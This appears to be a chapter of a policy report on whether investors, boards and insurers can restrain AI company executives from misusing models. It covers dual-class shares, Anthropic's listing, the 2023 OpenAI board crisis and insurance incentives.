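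Older studies found that investors pay less for shares in companies with unequal voting rights. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) used a comprehensive list of such companies in the United States from 1995 to 2002. It found that a company's value rose with its insiders' share of the profits and fell with their share of the votes. The paper then tried to separate cause from effect by using characteristics the companies had when they first listed their shares. The estimates stayed similar but became less certain, and Adams and Ferreira note that the result for votes lost nearly all its statistical significance. The result for financial stakes held up better, which fits the idea that leaders behave better when they bear more of the cost of their decisions.

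Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) looked for abuse by insiders in a sample of 503 companies with unequal voting rights. The wider the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their financial stake, the more chief executives earned and the worse investors reacted to the company's acquisitions. These are correlations, and companies that choose unequal votes may differ in other ways.

*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018, revised 2022) matches 563 American companies that listed with unequal votes between 1980 and 2019 to similar companies with equal votes. At the end of the listing year, the market valued the companies with unequal votes about 14% more highly relative to their assets. This premium appeared mainly where a founder aged 49 or under still held a top position. It faded and became a discount after about seven years. Over the same period,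 the average gap between insiders' share of the votes and their financial stake grew from about 15 percentage points to 23, and companies where the gap widened lost more value.

The early premium fits poorly with the simple theory that buyers will penalise a founder who keeps control. Buyers may think a young founder's freedom is worth more than it costs them. Or companies in high demand may get both a good price and the terms their founders want, which Cremers and colleagues cannot rule out. Either way, a founder about to list an AI company has little reason to expect a large penalty for refusing limits.

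Few controllers give up their extra votes later. Cremers and colleagues found that only about 18% of the companies in their full sample moved to equal votes within nine years. Their explanation matches the example above: controllers would lose their power and receive only their own share of any rise in value.

An expiry clause avoids this problem by settling the matter in advance. Cremers and colleagues think their results support a shareholder vote on whether to keep the unequal shares, held no earlier than seven years after listing. In a study of 920 companies by Kim and Michaely, which Adams and Ferreira also review, two-thirds had an expiry clause. Most of these clauses took effect only if the controllers transferred their shares or let their stake fall, and the controllers could avoid doing either. Aggarwal and colleagues found that founder-controlled companies were less likely to accept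 a clause triggered by a fixed date or an ownership threshold.

Seven years is also a long time in AI. A clause that ended a founder's control in 2033 would still leave the founder in control when the company trains a model in 2027.

Unequal votes may protect chief executives less than expected. Aran, Broughman and Pollman compared 79 companies that had unequal votes with similar companies that did not. Adams and Ferreira report that chief executives in the two groups resigned or were replaced by their boards at almost the same rate, 7.0% a year against 7.6%. In their own larger sample, Adams and Ferreira also found no sign that unequal votes lengthened chief executives' tenure. This is mildly reassuring about leaders who run a business badly, but a leader who successfully misuses an AI model might be running the business very well. None of these studies measures harm to people outside the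 company.

### The case for founder control

The best argument for leaving founders in control starts from the same gap in the share price. Suppose that delaying a model's release would cost shareholders 3 and spare the public an expected loss of 5. Shareholders who could replace the founder might well do so to get the model released, but a founder they cannot remove is free to delay it.

Economists make a similar argument about long-term projects. In a model by Chemmanur and Jiao, which Adams and Ferreira describe, a talented founder may avoid a valuable project that looks bad at first, because disappointing early results would invite a challenge for control. Extra votes remove that fear, but they also let an untalented founder slack off. Costly safety work could easily look like a bad project, especially if it works and nothing goes wrong.

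This is a serious argument, and it probably rules out giving ordinary shareholders control of an AI company as the remedy for a powerful founder. But Adams and Ferreira observe that any arrangement that shields the right visionaries "will protect the wrong ones as well". A founder who can delay a dangerous release against shareholders' wishes can also order one, or use the model privately, and nobody inside the company can stop them. A founder's good intentions today do not settle the matter either. Brockman and Sutskever worried that Musk would keep absolute control whatever he intended in 2017.

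The argument also justifies less than founders sometimes want. It is a reason to keep safety decisions away from people who profit from speed. A board chosen by people with no financial stake could protect a delay from shareholders and still dismiss a founder who misused a model, although the founder would have to trust whoever chose the board. Narrower limits require less trust. A founder could keep every vote and still accept a rule that nobody, including the founder, may run a model with the logs switched off unless a second person agrees. This rule would give shareholders no say over releases, so the fear of impatient shareholders is no reason to refuse it.

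## Do investors ask for limits on leaders?

Investors ask for many limits on company leaders, mostly to protect their investments. They want an outside firm to audit the accounts and independent directors to approve any deal between the company and its chief executive. Large shareholders also press boards for a succession plan in case the chief executive leaves.

These limits would catch some misuse of AI models. Suppose a chief executive lets their own private venture use the company's unreleased model for free. A rule against self-dealing should apply, as long as somebody counts access to a model as a transaction. An auditor might also notice if the venture used enough computing power to show up in the company's costs. But the limits would not cover the first section's example, in which a chief executive uses a model against a regulator, because that takes nothing from the shareholders.

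A succession plan helps less directly, by making it easier for a board to dismiss a leader. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. This test is closer to what the public needs, but it would do nothing about a model that only insiders are using.

### What OpenAI's investors asked for

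Microsoft, OpenAI's first large corporate investor, wanted access to its technology. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 about Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, recounts that Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and in 2020 obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3 and access to the model's weights. Some of Dario Amodei's team, then at OpenAI, thought the 2019 deal gave Microsoft more access than Sam Altman had described to them. They worried that OpenAI would struggle to stop the use of a model that turned out to be unsafe. If they were right, Microsoft's terms had weakened one of OpenAI's own checks.

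Later investors in OpenAI wanted a different legal structure. The company had capped investors' returns, and its non-profit board controlled the business. In October 2024, investors led by Thrive Capital put in $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports, their money would turn into debt if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

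Investors can make a company change its structure when they care enough. No comparable condition on how Altman or his colleagues use the models is publicly known.

OpenAI's first plan for meeting the conditions, in December 2024, would have weakened oversight of management, because the non-profit would have kept shares in the business but given up control of it. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and the non-profit kept its power over the board. SoftBank still paid in full, so it evidently cared more about getting ordinary shares with no cap on returns than about ending the non-profit's control. The investors' deadline put that control at risk, and public officials did more than investors to preserve it.

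OpenAI could also set terms for its investors. In the 2024 round, it reportedly asked them not to back certain rivals, including Anthropic and Musk's xAI. An investor competing for a place in such a round is unlikely to insist on a log of the chief executive's sessions.

### What Anthropic's buyers accepted

Anthropic's founders had no extra votes while the company was private. In *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, The Information reported that the company was planning to give them extra votes to help insulate its leaders from outside shareholders. According to The News International's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), Anthropic asked its existing shareholders in September to approve 50.1% of the votes for the seven co-founders, on a model borrowed from the software company Palantir. The listing went ahead with that share in place, so the existing investors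 presumably agreed to give up influence.

Some observers had expected the structure to make Anthropic less attractive to investors. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said shareholders generally dislike that status because it shifts power from them to the board. Before the filing, the data firm PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance 8.0, but thought the filing could move the score anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard. The unknowns included whether the founders would take control and whether the trust would keep its status.

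In a passage of the filing that Lichtenberg quotes, Anthropic warned that holders of the public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote.

Investors still bought the shares. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, reports that they sold at $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78. Anthropic also enlarged the sale from 825 million shares to 980 million, and raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Krudy quotes two sceptical investors. One thought the price was too high given the unknowns about the business, and the other thought buyers often do better by waiting. Krudy doesn't quote either of them objecting to the founders' votes.

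Investors reportedly ordered far more shares than were on offer, but the headline figures overstate demand. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX’s pace*, put orders at nearly seven times the shares on offer three days before trading began. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders*, warns that such orders are padded and non-binding. Kedrosky (2026), in *Anthropic and the IPO Oversubscription Myth*, explains that investors ask for far more than they want because they expect to receive only a fraction, and recalls once bidding for all of Facebook's offering.

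The price people paid for shares is better evidence. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the underwriters used their option to buy extra shares, and that the stock closed at $88.91 on its second day, about 7% above the offer price.

The founders' control may still have lowered the price investors paid for Anthropic. The bankers chose their price range after the structure was public, so the range may already have included a discount. Even a 1% discount would be worth $15 billion at this valuation, and nobody can observe what investors would have paid for the same company with equal votes. But any discount was too small to make the founders change the structure.

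Past returns also give buyers some reason to accept unequal votes. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology listings since 1980. In the three years after listing, companies with unequal votes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class of share did 2.4 points worse than comparable stocks. This is probably because founders of promising companies have the bargaining power to secure extra votes, but the reason need not matter to a buyer who only wants the return.

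### Partners without votes

Anthropic's largest business partners accepted even fewer formal powers. Alongside the public offering, seven companies bought $26 billion of Class N shares, which carry no general voting rights. According to Zinner, the buyers were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners. After the sale, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, also in Class N. Those two stakes were worth about $420 billion at the offering's valuation.

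Amazon and Google may prefer to hold no votes in Anthropic because votes in a company that competes with their own AI products could attract antitrust regulators, so their lack of votes doesn't show indifference. They and the other suppliers also have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on financing, which chip deliveries unlock payments and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner notes that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

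The contracts could limit leaders in ways that the shares cannot. After its purchase, Google still had $10 billion of conditional financing to offer. It could in principle make some future financing depend on an independent check of who uses Anthropic's internal models, including the executives. The chief executive could not lift such a condition alone. But the terms Zinner describes protect the suppliers' money and sales, and a chip company has little apparent reason to use its bargaining power for anything else.

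### The cost of losing one person

Even investors who worry about a founder may not want anyone to be able to dismiss the founder. If shareholders expect a company worth $1.5 trillion to lose 10% of its value when its founder leaves, they will support a dismissal only if they think keeping the founder would cost them more than $150 billion. Misuse by the founder that mainly hurts outsiders would seldom cost shareholders that much, unless it led to a ruinous lawsuit or a government ban.

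Founders can become harder to replace by doing their jobs well. According to Hao's book, Altman was the person who could use Microsoft's fear of falling behind Google to raise money for OpenAI's researchers. Each new investment paid for larger models and raised what employees hoped their shares would be worth, so investors and staff both came to depend on him. When the board dismissed him in 2023, investors were among those who pressed for his return.

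The change in Nvidia's share price after its CEO resigned is a small test of how much investors think one leader is worth. Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI companies use, and Jensen Huang had run it for 33 years when he resigned on 12 November 2026. Mills (2026) wrote in *Jensen Huang, an architect of the AI boom, resigns as Nvidia CEO* that it was "impossible to overstate" how critical he was to the company. According to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026), the shares fell as much as 14% at the open but ended the day down 4.34%. Two competitors, AMD and Broadcom, rose more than 5%.

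The one-day figure probably understates the loss, because bad news had been coming out for days. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026) gives the fall over five trading sessions, during which the wider market rose. But that figure may overstate the effect of losing Huang as chief executive, because he left during a scandal over an affair that included an allegation of Chinese spying, and some investors may also have feared trouble with the government.

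If the figures are taken at face value, investors thought Nvidia would be worth 4% to 13% less without Huang. That is a heavy loss, but it suggests they considered him far from irreplaceable. This is only one case, and the founder of a company that sells AI models might matter more or less than the founder of one that sells chips.

Investors had also done little to prepare for Huang's resignation. Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026) reports that Nvidia's board appointed its first chairman the same day and only then began to look for a permanent successor. A company that already had a chairman and a successor would presumably find it easier to lose or dismiss its leader.

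Dependence on a founder is a poor reason to oppose controls on access. A rule that a second person must approve the use of an unsafeguarded model leaves the founder in the job, and might prevent a scandal that would force them to resign. Investors who think they cannot do without a founder therefore have more reason than most to want such a rule, but there is little sign that they recognize this.

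### How shareholders voted at Meta and Alphabet

Shareholders of listed companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. In 2024 the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Meta and Alphabet to report on the risks of false information produced by generative AI. The proposals won about 17% of the votes at Meta and about 18% at Alphabet.

Those totals include the founders' votes. Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin had about 51% at Alphabet. The table's estimates of how everyone else voted are based on the assumption that the founders cast all their votes against the proposals.

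| Company | Support among all votes cast | Support among other holders, if all of them voted | Support among other holders, if three-quarters voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 17% | 44% | 52% |
| Alphabet | 18% | 37% | 43% |

Zuckerberg casts 61 of every 100 Meta votes that exist. If the other holders cast three-quarters of theirs, they add about 29, for a total of about 90. The proposal won 17% of that total, or about 15 votes, which equals roughly half of the 29 cast by the other holders.

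So roughly half of Meta's outside investors wanted the report. The proposal would have lost even if every outside investor had voted for it. Passing it would not have restrained Zuckerberg much either, because most American shareholder proposals are requests that the board may decline, and this one concerned the public's use of AI rather than executives' use of it.

Outside investors are more interested in getting votes for themselves. A proposal to give every Meta share one vote comes up regularly and wins about a quarter of the total vote. On the same assumptions, that is between 64% and 77% of the votes that Zuckerberg does not hold. These investors want to be able to remove him, but they have shown less interest in what he can do with the company's models while he is in charge.

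### Owners of the whole economy

Pension funds and index funds ought to have more reason than other investors to ask for limits on leaders. They own small stakes in nearly every large company, so they lose money when one company harms the others.

Suppose a fund owns 1% of every listed company, and the head of an AI company uses a model to steal secrets from rivals and customers. The AI company gains $10 billion in value and the others lose $40 billion. An investor who owns shares only in the AI company is better off. The fund gains $100 million on its AI company shares but loses $400 million on the rest, so it should be willing to give up some of the AI company's profits to prevent the theft.

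The largest funds do not vote as if they believed this. In the year to mid-2024, Vanguard supported none of the 400 environmental and social proposals it considered at American companies, a category that usually includes requests for reports on AI risk. BlackRock supported about 4% of such proposals worldwide. Both say they generally favour equal votes for equal shares, which again protects them as owners of the individual company. Vanguard's complete lack of support is hard to explain by flaws in the proposals, though some are surely badly written or too prescriptive.

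A better explanation is that fund managers gain little by campaigning for controls. A manager who does so at an AI company pays for the whole campaign, while competing funds that hold the same shares get the same benefit and can charge lower fees. Campaigning also carries legal risk. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their holdings to reduce coal production. A manager who uses a stake in one company to protect the rest of a portfolio could face a similar accusation.

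Index funds can't easily threaten not to invest, either. *‘Novel and extreme’* (Grice, 2026) reports that analysts and large institutional investors objected to SpaceX's governance before it listed in June 2026. A Korean article, *경영권 사수 장치 쌓인 스페이스X···상장 앞두고 기관투자자 '딜레마'* (김, 2026), explains why these objections had little force. SpaceX qualified for early entry to major stock indexes, and funds that track an index have to buy the stocks in it. Pension funds that could choose whether to invest were torn between better governance and the returns they might miss.

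Anthropic's listing produced the same split. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, published a letter urging caution about the offering. But some of the largest US public pension plans stood to profit from it, according to Hornstein's *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*.

Even a fund that consistently acted on the argument would care only about harm that lowers the value of its holdings. A leader could use a model to intimidate a regulator or tilt an election without lowering share prices, and the fund would then have no financial reason to object. The people whose pensions it manages would still have good reason to object as citizens.

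## What did the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis show?

In November 2023, OpenAI's investors helped to reverse the board's dismissal of Sam Altman as chief executive. The board dismissed him on a Friday and agreed to take him back the following Tuesday. The directors did not accuse him of misusing an AI model, but the crisis is still the best test so far of the power to dismiss a leader, because this board had full power to do so and used it.

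### From dismissal to return

Formally, OpenAI's directors answered to nobody in the business. OpenAI (2023) described its non-profit's board as the governing body for everything the company did. Most of the directors were independent and owned no shares, and no investor could vote them out.

The directors barely had the votes to dismiss Altman, though. The board's six members were Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independents, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Dismissing Altman took the votes of Sutskever and all three independents. Sutskever later testified (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*) that he had considered it for at least a year and had waited for a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left in quick succession, which gave him that majority. He also recalled discussing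 with Altman that autumn whether Toner should leave the board, and at one point supporting the idea. If an ally of Altman had taken her seat, the vote could have been tied.

On Friday 17 November the four announced that they had removed Altman and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would be interim chief executive. The only reason they gave was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay as an employee. He quit that day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three more people had left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

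After the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman and that this would go against its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. He also said the directors discussed a merger that weekend in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call about the merger, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended.

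Meanwhile, Murati began trying to bring Altman back. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

By Monday, Microsoft had announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI unit. OpenAI's staff then threatened to follow them. In a letter quoted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, they said Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, and they demanded that all the directors resign and that Altman and Brockman return. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). One was Sutskever, who wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

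The board gave in on Tuesday 21 November and agreed that Altman would run the company again. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Larry Summers and Bret Taylor joined him, with Taylor as chairman. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, he wrote that "we didn't lose a single employee".

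### What the participants said under oath

Much of the inside account comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit over a different question, whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Several witnesses had interests of their own. Sutskever still has a financial stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, and Murati now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab.

Sutskever had prepared the case against Altman in a 52-page memo, at the request of the independent directors. It began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever sent it by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions with the directors "disappear". Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences it described, and when OpenAI's lawyer asked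 why, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

One episode in the memo involved an internal control, OpenAI's deployment safety board, which reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip this review. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). She had checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's (Shopifreaks, 2026, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*).

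The memo appears to cover the same incident, involving GPT-4 Turbo, so the directors had a version of the story before they acted. But Sutskever had not asked Kwon about it and did not know whether the model eventually went through the safety board. If Murati's account is right, this was the most useful evidence the directors had, because it concerned a specific rule and a claim that one phone call could have tested.

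Toner and McCauley also testified about the dismissal. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the red flags that led the board to act. Toner criticised Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Bloomberg, Toner said Murati had waited to see what the outcome would be without realising that she would decide it.

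Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the board's conduct "amateur city". He said he could get no clear answer from the directors about why they had dismissed Altman, Courthouse News reports. He wanted to hire Altman and Brockman partly to keep them from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk. According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft took less than 24 hours after the dismissal to finish the legal work for a subsidiary that could employ them and potentially much of OpenAI's staff. This let Microsoft make Altman a credible offer in far less time than the board had spent deciding to dismiss him.

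### The law firm's review and the jury's verdict

In December 2023 the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, and that the board's public statement had described its reasons accurately. It also found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

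These two findings are compatible because a board with broad discretion may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts, even if nothing obliges it to. Taylor also told reporters that the review concluded the previous directors had acted in good faith, according to Daily Journal.

The review was more critical of how the directors dismissed Altman. They had not made a full inquiry, notified important partners in advance or given Altman a chance to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

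WilmerHale reported to Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. But a finding that Altman should be removed would have reopened the crisis they had been appointed to end. The public can judge the review only from its summary.

The review also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety. This appears to conflict with the safety board episode, but the directors may have cared more about the alleged lie than about any danger from the model. Such a lie would matter for the design of internal controls even if the model was harmless, because a chief executive who misstates whether a review applies can evade it.

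The trial did not settle any of this. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The jurors therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust or, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains, whether Microsoft had helped it do so. Nobody had asked them whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

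Musk had asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, so a win might have achieved what the board could not. His lawyer promised an appeal, but the judge suggested it would be difficult because the timing of the suit was a question of fact, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

### Why did staff and investors side with Altman?

The four common explanations are money, loyalty, the board's silence about its reasons, and fear that the company would collapse. They matter because each implies a different outcome for a better-prepared board with clear evidence that its chief executive has misused a model.

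Employees and investors both had money at stake. OpenAI's employees were about to be able to sell some of their shares, and press reports at the time described a sale led by Thrive Capital that valued the company at about $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after Altman returned. Microsoft had invested $13 billion since 2019, and according to Fortune (2023), the venture capital firms could have seen their investments go to zero. One of those firms, Vinod Khosla's, had been ready to back a new company run by Altman and Brockman, but could not do so once the two were inside Microsoft. Restoring Altman was then the investors' best way to protect their investments. Fortune also reported hearing that a venture capital firm had helped draft the staff letter.

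An invented example shows how much preparation could change this incentive. Suppose an employee's shares are worth $2 million if the company does well and nothing if it fails. The employee thinks the company has a 90% chance of doing well with Altman and a 40% chance without him. Altman's return is then worth $1 million to the employee, who would need to think very badly of him to oppose it. If the board had a respected successor ready and a promise from Thrive that the share sale would go ahead, the chance of doing well without Altman might rise to 80%, and his return would be worth only $200,000. The employee would still have a financial reason to support Altman, but evidence of serious misuse could outweigh it much more easily.

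Money can't explain everyone's behaviour. Sutskever testified that he had not worried about losing his shares, though he refused, on his lawyer's instructions, to say what they were worth.

Brockman and the three colleagues who left on the first day did so before Microsoft had offered them anything, which seems to reflect personal loyalty to Altman, or at least anger on his behalf. Loyalty is a poor explanation for the actions of Murati and Sutskever, the two insiders whose complaints mattered most. Murati testified that Altman had undermined her and was not always truthful, yet she was working for his return within days. Sutskever had wanted him dismissed but still signed the letter. If those two could back Altman without trusting him, some of the other signatories probably did too.

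A leader would lose some of this loyalty if there were clear proof of misuse, though probably least among the people closest to him. If those people run the computing systems or lead the research, a few of them could do a lot of damage by leaving. A board would want to know beforehand who they are. Sutskever's board did not know, and he testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

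The employees' letter was at least as much about the directors as about Altman. In the full text carried by DailyAI, employees criticized how the directors had dismissed him, said they lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI, and complained that they had given no written evidence for their allegations. Nadella also complained about the lack of evidence. The staff had to choose between Altman, whom they knew, and four directors who would not say what he had done.

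This is the most hopeful explanation, since a board can choose to explain itself. Evidence of wrongdoing would influence outsiders as well as staff. Microsoft could hire a man whose board had vaguely accused him of a lack of candour, but it would expose itself to investigation if it hired one whose board had published logs of him using a model to break into a regulator's computers.

But the directors had reasons for their secrecy. Their evidence came largely from Murati, who was now running the company, and publishing it might have exposed her. Interviewing more witnesses before firing Altman would have made him more likely to find out and have time to organise. WilmerHale needed about three months for its inquiry, and no board could investigate its chief executive in secret for that long. Tamper-proof logs would help because directors could read them without asking the chief executive's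 subordinates.

**Fear of collapse.** Murati gave this fear as her reason for acting quickly to bring Altman back, saying at a conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart otherwise. The executives gave the board the same warning, and Nadella testified that he was very worried that employees would leave en masse. Toner's remark that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission, which the letter repeats, is unlikely to have reassured employees.

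A fear of this kind can be self-fulfilling. Suppose every employee would rather stay if at least half of the others stay, and leave otherwise. The company then survives if they all expect their colleagues to stay and collapses if they all expect them to leave, even if their opinions of the chief executive are the same in both cases. Microsoft's offer made leaving easy and gave everyone the same place to go. Employees could then see from the growing list of signatures what the others were likely to do. So the fact that 97% signed doesn't show that 97% thought the dismissal was wrong.

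Evidence of misuse would not remove this fear, because a company can collapse after a justified dismissal as easily as after a mistaken one. To address the fear in advance, a board would need a successor whom the senior staff had already accepted, promises from the main investor and the supplier of computing power, and a plan to speak to employees within hours.

Fear that the company would collapse was probably the main reason employees signed the letter, since it explains why some people who distrusted Altman still wanted him back. That fear is hard to separate from concern about money, because a collapse would have made the shares worthless. The board's silence made both worries worse. But nobody has published a survey of why employees signed, and the best-known accounts come from senior people explaining their own conduct years later.

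### When the company can leave with its leader

The crisis is a single case, but it shows that a board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive is not always a binding control. OpenAI's directors had the votes, and no court or shareholder overruled them. They lost because the staff could leave with Altman for Microsoft, which had the money and computers to continue the work. OpenAI already trained and ran its models on Microsoft's machines, so the directors could withhold little from a team that moved there. By Monday, they could keep Altman out only by risking the loss of almost all of OpenAI's staff.

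The dismissal kept Altman out of his job for four days, which might have interrupted his misuse of a model if he had been misusing one. But the outcome was discouraging for future directors, because three of the four who voted to dismiss him lost their seats. Three years later, Stokel-Walker concludes that the mechanisms for overseeing AI companies may be weaker than they appear.

How well the case carries over to the largest AI companies in 2026 depends on how easily the same things could leave again.

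As AI companies grow, their staff may find it harder to leave together. OpenAI had 770 employees in 2023, few enough for Microsoft to promise all of them jobs. Few employers could hire the entire staff of a company worth more than $1 trillion and match the value of their shares. A smaller group could still seriously harm the company by leaving. Fortune (2023) reported that the software company Salesforce offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, so the best researchers did not depend on Microsoft for another job.

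A company keeps the capital it has already raised if its leader leaves. Anthropic kept the money from its listing regardless of what its shareholders thought afterward. Investors' threat to follow a departing leader is stronger against a company that needs its next round of funding within months, as OpenAI often has. Access to computing power depends on contracts. A supplier that also competes in AI, as Microsoft does, may see a boardroom crisis as a chance to hire the company's research team. A board could reduce that risk by getting the supplier to agree in advance not to hire the company's staff during a leadership dispute.

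Dismissal is still risky despite these differences. They suggest that a board should prepare to dismiss a leader long before it suspects anyone, when asking for a successor or a supplier's promise looks like ordinary planning. If the board already suspects a leader, the same requests would alert that leader.

### Limits that leave the leader in the job

Supporters of internal controls can reasonably reply that the board was inexperienced and unprepared, relied on second-hand evidence, and used its most drastic power. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about limits that don't require anyone to lose their job, such as two-person authorisation. When a second person refuses a request, the company's shares keep their value and employees don't have to decide whether to move to Microsoft.

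A leader could threaten to resign over a rule requiring the company to log all access to a dangerous model, and investors might take the threat seriously. But the leader would have to explain why running the company requires unlogged access. Altman did not have to defend such a demand in November 2023, because the dispute was about his candour in general.

Murati's testimony gives a small example of a narrower check. By her account, Altman told her that a review did not apply, and she asked Kwon, the general counsel, whose answer differed. She discovered the discrepancy without a board vote or a majority of the staff, because she thought to ask. The check would have depended less on her if a written rule had let only the general counsel grant exemptions, in a signed note to the safety board.

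The reply has limits, because the second person still relies on the board for protection, and a board that fears another staff revolt may not step in if the chief executive dismisses that person. But the board has milder options than firing the chief executive, as Altman's board did. It could reinstate the second person, suspend the chief executive's access to internal models or hire an outside firm to read the logs. None of these requires choosing a new leader, and employees would have much less reason to resign over them than over the chief executive's dismissal.

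The crisis also shows how fast the people around a leader can change. In five days, OpenAI had three chief executives and lost most of the directors who had challenged Altman. If the second approver for sensitive access had sided with those directors, Altman's allies might well have demanded a new approver as part of the settlement. One protection is to require anyone, including a newly appointed board, to give staff 30 days' notice, which is longer than the crisis lasted, before replacing the approver or deleting the logs.

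## Can insurers make AI companies restrain their executives?

An insurer shares its client's losses but not its profits. If a chief executive misuses a model and the share price rises, shareholders may be content, but the insurer gains nothing and may have to pay the victims. Insurers therefore have a motive, which investors often lack, to restrain executives. How far they act on it depends on how much they could lose and how much of an executive's conduct they can see.

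### How an insurer governs a client

When a company wants to insure a warehouse against fire, the insurer first asks about the sprinklers and may refuse coverage if there are none. It can charge less for a safer building, or make working sprinklers a condition of the policy and send someone to inspect them. It usually leaves the first part of any loss with the owner, so the owner still has a reason to be careful. After a fire, the insurer investigates and may refuse to pay if the owner had shut the sprinklers off. It can also exclude some kinds of loss, such as arson by the owner.

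Insurers could in principle use the same tools to restrain an AI company's chief executive. They could ask whether the chief executive can run a model with logging turned off, and charge more if so. They could also require two-person authorisation and have their own inspectors read the logs.

Insurers have changed whole industries this way. Fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. State and local governments almost always write the association's model codes into law. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, partly credits insurers' engineers with halving American workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, after the law had made employers pay for accidents.

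Insurance can also make clients careless, because someone else will pay for the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurance improves safety only if the insurer's inspections and conditions prevent more harm than this carelessness causes.

### When a discount would pay for a control

Suppose restricting executives' access to models without safeguards would cost an AI company $2 million a year, mostly to pay the people who approve requests and read the logs. Suppose also that the restriction would cut the yearly chance of a leader's misuse leading to claims large enough to use up the company's liability policy from 1% to 0.5%. The insurer would then save an average of 0.5% of the policy limit each year, and would pass on at most that much as a discount.

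| Policy limit | Largest yearly discount | Result for the company after paying for the lock |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.25 million | Loses $1.75 million |
| $300 million | $1.5 million | Loses $0.5 million |
| $400 million | $2 million | Breaks even |
| $2 billion | $10 million | Gains $8 million |

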